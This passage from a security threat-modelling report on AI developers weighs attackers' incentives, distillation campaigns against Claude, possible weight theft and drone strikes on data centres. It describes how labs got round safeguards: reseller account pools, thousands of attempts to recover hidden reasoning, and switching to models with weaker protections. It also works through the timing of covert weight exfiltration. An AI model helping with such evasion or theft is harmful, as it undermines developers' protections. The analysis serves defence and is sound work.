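before subtracting the cost of finding it. Suppose that the gang's $50,000 went entirely on finding a flaw, and that each use has a 20 percent chance of exposing it. The gang can expect five uses, worth $150,000 each, for a total profit of $700,000. An AI company that runs the same customer-support software as thousands of other firms could become one of the victims of a gang that has no interest in AI. Leading weights don't offer the same economy, because only a handful of companies hold them.

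Banerjee and Aarne point out that even states have a limited stock of unreported flaws, which are their best tools, and may not want to waste one on a low-priority target. A state has to weigh what it would gain from using a flaw against every later operation that the flaw could have served.

### When a defence moves the attacker

Suppose the developer in the example gets much better at detecting distillation, and the state's chance of success falls from 90 to 20 percent. The gain from distillation drops from $170 million to $30 million. Stealing the weights is still worth $80 million, so the state switches to theft. Theft becomes the better option once distillation's chance of success falls below 45 percent, where both options are worth $80 million.

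The state is worse off, since its best option has fallen from $170 million to $80 million. The developer may be worse off too, because it can't recall stolen weights. To prevent the switch, the developer would have to cut the chance of theft from 10 percent to below 5 percent at the same time. Below 2 percent, the state would lose money on theft even if it had no alternative.

A private rival would react differently to the same defence, because an attacker switches targets only if it has the skills for the second one. The rival may be as good at distillation as the state, but it has no spies or burglars. If its chance of stealing weights is 0.1 percent, the attempt loses $19 million on average, so it keeps distilling for a smaller gain.

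Attackers may respond to a defence by changing target, waiting, adding resources or changing their method, which NIST calls threat shifting. Schechter and Smith argue that a company benefits from being an unattractive target, because a thief's spree may end before the thief reaches it. A developer doesn't get this benefit when an attacker moves between its own systems, because it also bears any loss from the second attack.

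Research on terrorism provides the best-known evidence of displacement. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply over the next three years. The economist Walter Enders found that kidnappings and hostage-takings had replaced the hijackings one for one, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. His co-author Todd Sandler told the US National Science Foundation that hostage-taking increased where facilities were poorly protected. Fortifying US embassies likewise reduced attacks on the buildings, but assassinations of officials and soldiers outside them increased.

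A one-for-one replacement is an extreme result, and other researchers doubt that it is typical. Hsu and Apel (2015) revisited the metal detectors in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* and noted that, in research on crime prevention, displacement is "far from inevitable" and often depends on the details of the incidents. Protection at one place sometimes reduces crime at unprotected places too, perhaps because offenders don't know where the protection ends.

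A 2009 review by Guerette and Bowers, reproduced in part by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, covered 102 studies of crime prevention. The studies contained 572 checks for displacement or for benefits that spread to places or people outside the project. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the checks and a spreading benefit in 27 percent. In the 80 checks that concerned a change of target, the figures were 33 and 24 percent. These percentages don't measure how large the shifts were, and findings about burglars and car thieves are only a loose guide to how intelligence agencies behave. They do suggest that a developer should treat displacement as a serious possibility rather than a certainty.

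### Whom punishment deters

The term qL in the formula represents punishment. The next table also uses invented numbers. In it, the gang attacks the customer database and the state steals the weights. The table adds an engineer who has been offered $2 million by the state for successfully copying the weights. The engineer has a 50 percent chance of success and no expenses.

| Attacker | Gain before punishment | q | L | Gain after punishment |
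|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang within reach of the police | $100,000 | 0.05 | $4 million | −$100,000 |
| Gang in a country that protects it | $100,000 | 0.001 | $4 million | $96,000 |
| State | $80 million | 0.2 | $100 million | $60 million |
| Bribed engineer | $1 million | 0.3 | $5 million | −$500,000 |

The threat of punishment deters the engineer and the gang within reach of the police, but it hardly affects the gang abroad, because its members face the same sentence with almost no chance of serving it.

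For the state, L means sanctions, diplomatic trouble and retaliation, which Banerjee and Aarne list as restraints on states that attack American companies. In the example, they aren't enough to deter theft. If the state has a 20 percent chance of exposure, the penalties would have to exceed $400 million for it to expect a loss from theft, but anything over $250 million would make it return to distillation, even with the developer's better defences in place. Deterrence can therefore also move attackers from one kind of attack to another if it covers only the first.

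If the bribe is too small to justify the engineer's risk, the state can raise its offer. The engineer breaks even at $3 million and comes out ahead above that. An extra million or two matters little to a buyer who values the weights at $1 billion. Severe penalties will still deter many employees, some of whom would refuse any sum, but they do little to change the state's calculation.

Detection can reduce an attacker's gain even if the attacker's country won't arrest them. In Schechter and Smith's model, doubling the chance that a theft exposes the security flaw it used halves the flaw's value to the thief. In the earlier example, raising that chance from 20 to 40 percent cuts the gang's takings from $750,000 to $375,000. The reduction depends on victims sharing what they learn, so that other companies can fix the flaw before the gang attacks them.

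### Limits of the formula

For a state, the least certain input is V, the value it places on the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes weights as potentially worth billions of dollars commercially, in addition to their strategic value for national security. That strategic value has no market price. In the example, if the state values the weights at $200 million instead of $1 billion, theft only breaks even. At $10 billion, the expected gain from theft is $980 million, and no plausible improvement in distillation would match that.

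What an attacker would gain also changes over time. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as AI takes over more AI research, a leading model will earn more for its developer by doing research inside the company than by answering customers. This would raise the value of stealing unreleased weights relative to anything the public service offers. A developer should therefore repeat the estimate when its models improve, even if the attackers haven't changed.

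The probabilities are guesses as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. That could mean that few people try, that many try and fail, or that some succeed unnoticed. Nobody can calculate a success rate from this record, even after adding the one or two leaks of leading models that RAND counts. NIST warns that risk assessments are often imprecise.

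Break-even points are therefore more useful than point estimates. The invented state can expect to profit from stealing weights if its chance of success is above 2 percent, and the gang if its chance is above 10 percent. Experts who can't agree on whether a state's chance is 8 or 30 percent may still agree that it is above 2 percent.

Ideological attackers fit the formula less well. Schechter and Smith distinguish thieves from terrorists and model only the thieves, who they assume avoid attacks that will probably lose them money. For a protester, V might be publicity, which an arrest in front of cameras could increase. But the terrorists in Enders's data did respond to metal detectors. People who don't fear prison may still care whether an attack will work, so physical protection can affect attackers whom the law doesn't deter.

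The example also forces the state to choose between stealing and distilling, when a rich state can do both. Suppose that distillation adds nothing once the state has the weights, and that the two attempts succeed or fail independently. The state has a 10 percent chance of getting the weights and an 81 percent chance of failing at that but succeeding at distillation. Its expected gain is:

0.1 × $1 billion + 0.81 × $200 million − $30 million = $232 million

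Combining the attacks gains more than either alone, so a state with enough money and staff would attempt both from the start. If the developer cuts distillation's success rate to 20 percent, the combined gain falls to $106 million, but the state tries just as hard to steal the weights. Displacement happens only if both attacks need the same scarce resource, such as skilled operators or unreported flaws. If the attacker has plenty of both, the developer has to assume it is already trying to steal the weights during the distillation.

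## States and rival developers that want the technology

The hypothetical state in the last example would distil a rival's model while also trying to steal its weights. In the public record of real attacks, distillation is far more common than weight theft. By Anthropic's count, Chinese developers have run about 200 million unauthorised exchanges with its Claude models, but there is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a leading developer's weights. Some thefts may have stayed hidden, but the two methods also differ greatly in what an attacker needs to carry them out.

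### Three routes to the same technology

| | Stealing weights | Stealing algorithmic insights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Research storage or serving machines | Staff, laptops, code and documents | The public application and API |
| What the attacker needs | A way in, through hacking, spies or bribery, and a way to move very large files | Access to people or documents, and researchers who can use what they learn | A capable model of its own, training chips and many accounts |
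| What the attacker gets | The complete model, without filters or monitoring | Methods it can apply to every later model | Selected skills, inside its own model |
| What the attacker still lacks | The methods behind the model, and so the next version | Training data, chips and time | The weights, the design and the original's full performance |

The best route depends on what the attacker already has. A state with good spies but no serious AI developer can do little with distillation, so it would gain more from stolen weights, which would give it a working model straight away, provided it has the chips to run it. A rival developer has little prospect of stealing weights, but its researchers could make good use of a competitor's research notes or a few million answers from that competitor's model.

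Weights also go out of date. A thief who can't improve a stolen model has to steal its successor to keep up, possibly within months. Insights keep their value longer if they apply to later models, although competitors may discover or publish the same ideas.

### Moving terabytes unseen

A terabyte of weights takes about 2.2 hours to cross a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and a research cluster has little legitimate reason to send that much data to an unfamiliar address. A thief could send the files more slowly to blend into other traffic. A terabyte takes nearly 12 days at one megabyte per second and about 116 days at 100 kilobytes per second.

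A slow transfer has its own risk, because the thief has to stay unnoticed until it ends. If the defender has a 2 percent chance of discovering the theft on any given day, the thief has a 78 percent chance of completing a 12-day transfer (0.98^12) but only about a 10 percent chance of completing a 116-day transfer (0.98^116). The slower transfer is safer only if it cuts the daily chance of discovery roughly tenfold.

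A written description of a new training method might fill ten pages, or about 30 kilobytes, which is small enough to email. An employee who memorises the method can leave with it without producing any network traffic. Using it is harder, because someone has to recognise which of a laboratory's many ideas matters and then reproduce the result with different data and chips.

Distillation can involve as much data as the theft of weights. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. If each answer took up 8 kilobytes, or very roughly 2,000 tokens, the total would be 1.2 terabytes. Collecting that data didn't require bypassing security controls, because the service is designed to send answers to its users. The defender has to identify which users are distilling the model.

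### How distillation works

Developers call the imitating model the *student* and the stronger original the *teacher*. They routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of such attacks.

A developer can use the teacher's output in two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to imitate the teacher's answers. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts tasks and learns from its scores, so the teacher can supply the tasks or the scores. In some of the requests that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Claude graded answers against a marking scheme.

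The teacher's most valuable output is its reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A student trained on these steps can imitate them, which is easier than learning to solve hard problems from the final answers alone. Anthropic gives users a summary of Claude's reasoning to make copying harder, and several laboratories have tried to recover the original text.

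One laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, according to Anthropic. The great majority failed, but the laboratory reused the successful ones in a larger campaign. Even if each technique had only a one in a thousand chance of working, 12,000 tries would produce about 12 successes, and one may be enough.

Distillation mostly helps with post-training, the later stages of training that refine how a model handles particular tasks. Pretraining, which comes first, gives a model its basic abilities and uses most of the computing power in a flagship release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects blocks on distillation to slow Chinese developers' intermediate releases soonest, because those depend on post-training. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), he said limits on remote computing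 would have a major effect on pretraining.

A rival can also use the model it is copying to help with its own AI development. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and advance research on model architecture, and that SenseTime used it to write a distillation pipeline and monitor training runs. Through the consumer service, these companies bought research help as well as outputs to train on, but they did not get Anthropic's own research secrets.

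### The US advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI publicly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. Their advisory, AA26-251A, alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The table is based on the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), with the details for Z.AI from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

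| Company | Period | Alleged use | US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | R1 and V3: reasoning, writing, legal work | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1; GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Mini, GPT-4 Nano, GPT-5; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; Grok 4 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Kimi K2 and K3: coding, mathematics | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, Opus 4.1, Fable 5; GPT-3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-oss-20b; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Image, Nano Banana; Grok Code Fast-1 |
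| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Qwen: coding, customer service, images | Claude 4, Opus and Sonnet; GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | M2: reasoning, coding | Claude Code, Sonnet 4, Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Step 4: coding, agents | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and 4.5; GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 (including its Codex version), GPT-5 Pro and Mini |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | By mid-2026 | Reasoning | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.8 |

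The DeepSeek entry can't be right exactly as written, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after the period the agencies give and months after DeepSeek released R1. It can't have helped train the original R1, although it might have contributed to a later update. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download for free. These problems don't undermine the general accusation, but they make it risky to match a particular American model to a particular Chinese one on this evidence.

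The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. They also dispute DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. That criticism is fair if the data came from distillation, but nobody has published an estimate of how much the data would add to the cost.

The agencies judge that the Chinese state was likely aware, which is a weaker claim than saying it approved, and much weaker than saying it directed the activity. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Officials therefore almost certainly knew about the technique, but this doesn't establish that they knew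 about particular networks of false accounts.

One of Anthropic's findings makes close state direction less likely. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with China's military, unknowingly sent it surveillance data on one person. The data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military sites. A government in charge of the campaign would presumably have kept such records away from Claude.

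### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic published its first accusations in February 2026 and a longer set in September. The September report names seven companies. The counts in the table are lower bounds.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count | Accounts that Anthropic describes in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in one pool |
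| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in the network that relayed customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | No count | No count |
| SenseTime | None | No count | No count | No count |

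The February total was over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The five September counts add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times as many, but the increase can't be treated as a growth rate because the counts cover different periods and Anthropic had improved its detection. The different periods also distort comparisons between companies. Alibaba's total is more than twelve times DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks, roughly half of Alibaba's daily average over three months.

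Not every exchange provides a training example for a student model. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already extracted. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the results for training.

Anthropic's September report names seven companies, and the government's advisory names six. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu appear in both. Anthropic's report also names Xiaomi and SenseTime, while the advisory also names StepFun. The lists probably differ because Anthropic and the agencies could see different activity at different times. The advisory covers several American developers' models from late 2024 onwards, and it dates StepFun's activity to late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic's report covers only campaigns against Claude that the company disrupted after February 2026.

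Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence. In February it traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't inspect the logs, but OpenAI has made similar accusations. It told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. VOA reports that OpenAI also linked people associated with Moonshot to part of an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning.

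Most of the companies reached Claude through resellers, which the trade calls *transfer stations*. These businesses operate thousands of accounts, often in false names, and sell access to customers in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. In a case from February, one network ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second.

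Some laboratories can collect a model's answers from other people's conversations with it. SenseTime bought records of such conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a reselling business through a shell company, apparently to harvest its customers' exchanges. A rival could still get answers this way even if the developer blocked all of the rival's own accounts.

Even at full price, distillation would be cheap for companies of this size. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $7.5 million at an assumed five cents each. That is similar in scale to the $10 million that the hypothetical state in the previous section paid for a campaign, so that figure was at least plausible. Shared subscriptions would reduce the bill, and stolen keys would pass it to someone else.

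### How much the student learns

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the US president's chief science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum about Chinese distillation campaigns. He accused foreign entities, mainly based in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract American models' capabilities. But he also wrote that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Asia Times reported. They do let a foreign company release products that perform comparably on selected benchmarks at lower cost, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*.

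A benchmark is a fixed test, and a model trained on another model's answers to similar questions may do better on it than on unfamiliar work. The gap between a distilled model and its teacher could therefore be wider in practice than in published scores. Still, Chinese models' scores have improved a great deal. A Stanford institute judged that the performance gap between top American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", according to an Associated Press story carried by the US radio station WYSU (2026).

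Public evidence doesn't show how much of that progress came from distillation, which is the central factual question in the dispute. A good test would train the same model twice, once with the American answers and once without, and compare the results. Anthropic says its experiments found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that a student model can pick up dangerous biological or cyber abilities from conversations that contain little about those subjects, and that the teacher's safeguards don't carry over. It didn't give figures, and its experiments can't establish how much Alibaba or Moonshot gained.

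Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the clearest example of the disagreement. NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. According to VOA, Moonshot has denied that K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. Both could have contributed. Anthropic's published account of Moonshot mainly concerns Claude Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes in detail is Zhipu's. The claim about K3 therefore has less public support than the broader claim that Moonshot extracted data from Anthropic's models.

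Recent delays suggest that the Chinese developers still need large amounts of computing power and can't produce leading models through distillation alone. In November 2026, a US rule began to restrict overseas data centres that rent advanced computing to companies based in China. A person familiar with Moonshot told VOA that, without any overseas computing, the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. Zhipu's next flagship, which observers expected in November, was already late.

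### Theft, breach of contract or normal practice

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless on 9 September and described distillation as a neutral method that companies use worldwide, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry said that American companies extensively distil Chinese models, and that US security agencies were defending private companies' unfair terms, including restrictions on where customers may live. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appeared in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

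The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. Its charge of double standards is weaker, because many Chinese developers publish their weights and permit others to build on them. An American company that distils such a model in line with its licence has the owner's permission, but Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China and had not given these companies permission.

Some critics find Anthropic's complaint hypocritical because AI developers commonly train on copyrighted work without asking, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. Others think Anthropic is trying to get its competitors regulated more tightly. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). It has also long supported US restrictions on chip exports to China, and its February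 report uses distillation as an argument for them. These are good reasons to examine its claims about consequences closely, but they have little bearing on whether the accounts were fraudulent.

A more substantial objection is that distillation breaches a contract rather than a security system. The distiller doesn't break into the research cluster and receives only answers that the service provides to customers. The Straits Times notes that distillation is not in itself illegal. Even the NSA, CISA and FBI describe the unauthorised access partly as a violation of the companies' terms of use. On this view, a company should respond to a customer who uses the answers for forbidden training by closing the account or suing.

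That description fits a company that pays for an account in its own name. It fits the recorded campaigns less well because, according to Anthropic, the resellers that served them also used stolen credit cards and API keys. Stealing a key is an attack on the customer who owns it, whatever the buyer does with the answers. Recovering reasoning that the developer deliberately hid also goes beyond ordinary use, because it defeats a technical control. A threat model can treat these acts separately, since a developer may tolerate a company's use of its own paid account, while the theft of keys calls for warning the customer and perhaps the police.

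The Straits Times reported that, at meetings in Chengdu in July, US officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the activity could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side said it was open to acting in such cases but made no concrete commitments, according to the newspaper.

In the expected-gain formula's terms, these companies have faced a high chance of exposure, q, but only a small penalty, L. Kratsios's memorandum was a policy statement without sanctions, according to The Next Web. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July. By mid-October the US had not put any of the developers on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet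 It Is Taking Action*. In May, Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, had doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories, and the large campaigns that Anthropic recorded between May and July support his view.

### Break-ins at developers' own systems

Little public information exists about state intrusions into AI developers' internal systems. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed thefts of model weights up to December 2025, and the main US accusations of 2026 concern answers that companies collected from public AI services. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to protect leading models from theft by foreign adversaries, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. The order suggests that the government takes the danger seriously,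 but it doesn't show that such a theft has happened.

According to Security Management, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was investigating claims that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities that it had released only to selected organisations. Even if the claims were true, being able to query the model would not have given those users its weights. The criminal operation that tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model was also seeking access, and Anthropic gave no indication that a state was behind it.

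The Russian espionage group that used AI to rebuild its malware provides a better-documented example of a state stealing related technology, though its victims were drone companies. The group copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. Anthropic reports that it also stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built. It learned the product's architecture, its parts list and which suppliers it depended on, along with details of an unannounced product.

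A military drone's vision system has no public interface, so the group could not have learned much about it by posing as a customer and broke in to get the information. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer's unreleased model. The drone case can't show how well such a group would do against a developer with stronger defences than a parts manufacturer.

States may have tried to steal model weights even though no case is public, since a spy who has copied weights has good reason to keep quiet. A threat model should record state theft of weights as unconfirmed and estimate its likelihood from states' capabilities and motives rather than from the lack of public cases.

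### When the public service is enough

A rival developer that wants to improve particular skills in its own model can usually get what it needs from a competitor's consumer service, which offers the competitor's best public abilities at low cost and without espionage. Every campaign in Anthropic's September report targeted generally available models. The company saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which were not available to the general public.

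Better defences don't necessarily push such a rival to attempt a break-in. Zhipu first tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, and gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. This was the kind of displacement described in the previous section, but from one public service to another. As long as some developer sells a good model with weaker protection, a rival that lacks the skills for a break-in has little reason to attempt one.

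A state that wants an unreleased model has to attack training infrastructure. The same is true if it wants the research methods behind the next generation, which a model's answers reveal poorly, if at all. For a released model, it could instead steal the weights from the machines that serve it, and it might do so for secrecy. Anthropic could describe the Russian group's operations because the group ran them through Claude. If a state ran a stolen copy on its own machines, the developer couldn't see or block its requests.

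Chip restrictions may make training infrastructure a more attractive target relative to consumer AI services. They make pretraining harder, and distillation is a poor substitute for pretraining. Stolen weights let the thief skip pretraining, and running a model takes far fewer chips than creating one. A method that halves the computing power needed for training is most useful to a developer that can't buy more. If the November rule works as intended, Chinese developers will have less use for answers they lack the chips to train on, and the Chinese state will have more reason to want the weights and methods that American developers keep inside their research clusters.

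## States, activists and extremists that want to stop or damage AI

Some attackers would rather break an AI system than copy it. A government may fear what a rival will do with AI, an army may see the enemy's computers as part of the war effort, and an activist may think that nobody should build such systems. None of them needs to transfer files out, which is the slowest part of stealing weights. Two wars in 2026 produced the first large set of cases, and people often cite the best-known case as evidence for something it doesn't show.

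### The Gulf strikes

On 1 March 2026, early in a war between Iran and the US and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to a statement by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, carried by Fortune (2026).

AWS divides each region into *availability zones*, groups of data centres that are supposed to fail independently. The strikes took two of the UAE region's three zones offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Customers lost rented servers, file storage and databases. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region.

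Zones work well against accidents, which rarely happen in two places at once. If each of three zones had an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, the chance of losing at least two that month would be about 0.03 percent. That calculation doesn't apply when an attacker chooses both targets, because the failures are no longer independent. AWS's Bahrain region lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline, and AWS said the damage exceeded what its redundancy could withstand.

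Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted to identify the role such centres play in the enemy's military and intelligence work. Bombing a data centre is a poor way to learn its role, so the statement is better read as an accusation that the site supports such work. The accusation has some basis, because the US military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. But Kahn found no public information on whether the strikes affected any military computing, and AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim.

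The Iranian news agency Mehr News later made the argument in legal-sounding terms. Its article *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه* ("The shadow of war over the region's AI infrastructure") contends that a data centre serving both the economy and military aims loses the immunity of a civilian facility. By that standard, almost any large commercial cloud could be a target, since armies now rent computers from the same companies as civilian customers.

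### Ordinary cloud services or AI training?

On the public evidence, Iran's strikes in the Gulf hit general-purpose computing that it associated with the US military. The strikes are often used as evidence that states have begun to attack AI training, but every service known to have failed was an ordinary cloud service. AWS has not mentioned a training run in its statements, Iran did not mention one in its stated reason for the strikes, and no developer has said that it lost one. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls the strikes the first publicly confirmed military attack on "AI-capable data centers", which is true in the sense that most modern data centres can run some AI.

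In early April, Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video that threatened Stargate UAE with "complete and utter annihilation", according to TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Stargate UAE is a $30 billion cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI and other American firms, as the first phase of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Iran would strike if the US went ahead with threatened attacks on Iranian civilian infrastructure, so the dispute was about power stations and bridges rather than AI.

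Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) argued that the threat had to be taken seriously because Iran had already struck commercial data centres, and such targets remained active despite a ceasefire. The threatened strike did not occur. The video included a map of the site, which is near an air base that hosts US troops. The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that it was correct, so a developer can't plan on keeping a building of that size secret.

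### What has happened since

On 15 September, AWS said it could not recover data held only in its Bahrain region or in one of the three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them. Some customers therefore lost data permanently after what began as an interruption. An AI developer in the same position would lose any partly trained model whose only saved copies were on the site.

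The Emirati authorities are reconsidering the design of the Abu Dhabi campus. Sources told Reuters that the single site of 26 square kilometres would probably become a network of data centres across the country, with some underground and the most sensitive inside mountains (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The first phase would stay where it is, with added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

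Investors have mostly stayed in the Gulf. Construction on more than $100 billion of large AI projects there has continued without broad stoppages, though insurance costs have risen sharply, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Iran renewed its threats in October, when the speaker of its parliament announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish governments and firms that give money, land or energy to AI companies Iran considers complicit in attacks on it. If this works, it will slow construction without further drone attacks.

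### Yandex, where the machines did train models

A Ukrainian drone strike in Russia is a better example of an attack on training infrastructure. On 8 October 2026, the drone started a fire at a data centre in Sasovo belonging to Yandex, Russia's main search and cloud company. The site held two of the company's three supercomputers for training neural networks, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). Yandex had used them to train YandexGPT, its large language model.

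Drones hit another Yandex data centre in Kaluga the next day and a third in Vladimir, home of the remaining supercomputer, on 11 October. Drones then hit a site belonging to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, on 14 October and one serving the social network VKontakte on 18 October. Yandex had practised for losing one of its six data centres but not three in four days, according to Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026).

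It is less certain that Ukraine meant to hit AI training. The Sasovo data centre occupies part of a machine-tool plant with links to the defence industry, and Meduza could not establish whether the data centre or the plant was the target. Five data centres were hit in eleven days, so the series as a whole is very unlikely to have been an accident, but the likely motive was retaliation. Since 23 September, Russian strikes had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, which Russia's defence ministry accused of handling intelligence for Ukraine's forces. President Volodymyr Zelensky did not claim the Yandex strikes but said Ukraine always responds "in mirror-like fashion" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*).

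The damage to the supercomputers is also unconfirmed. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), citing the science outlet T-invariant, reported that all three had shut down indefinitely, that soot had got into the server racks, and that cleaning could take half a year. This is a Ukrainian outlet's account of an enemy's losses, though the detail about soot may well be accurate. Mint's *Decoded* called the long-term effect on Russian AI uncertain.

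The most powerful of these supercomputers ranked 19th in the world in 2021 and would now rank about 101st, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. An American developer with enough money could easily replace that much computing power. Sanctions restrict Russia's access to advanced chips, so the same fire does more harm there.

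The strikes on the training site also disrupted Yandex's voice assistant, chatbots, email and document storage. Customers felt the effects before anyone could say whether the supercomputers had survived.

### The argument for deterrence by sabotage

None of these strikes was an attempt to stop a country from building an AI so powerful that it could dominate everyone else. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that such attempts are coming. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument has four premises:

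- A state that first controls *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, could gain decisive superiority over its rivals.
- If that state lost control of the system, its rivals would suffer as well, so they have reason to stop the project whether it would succeed or fail.
- Rivals can find out about a large AI project and damage it, because it depends on people, networks, power and big buildings.
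- States understand all this, so the prospect of sabotage discourages each of them from making a bid for dominance.

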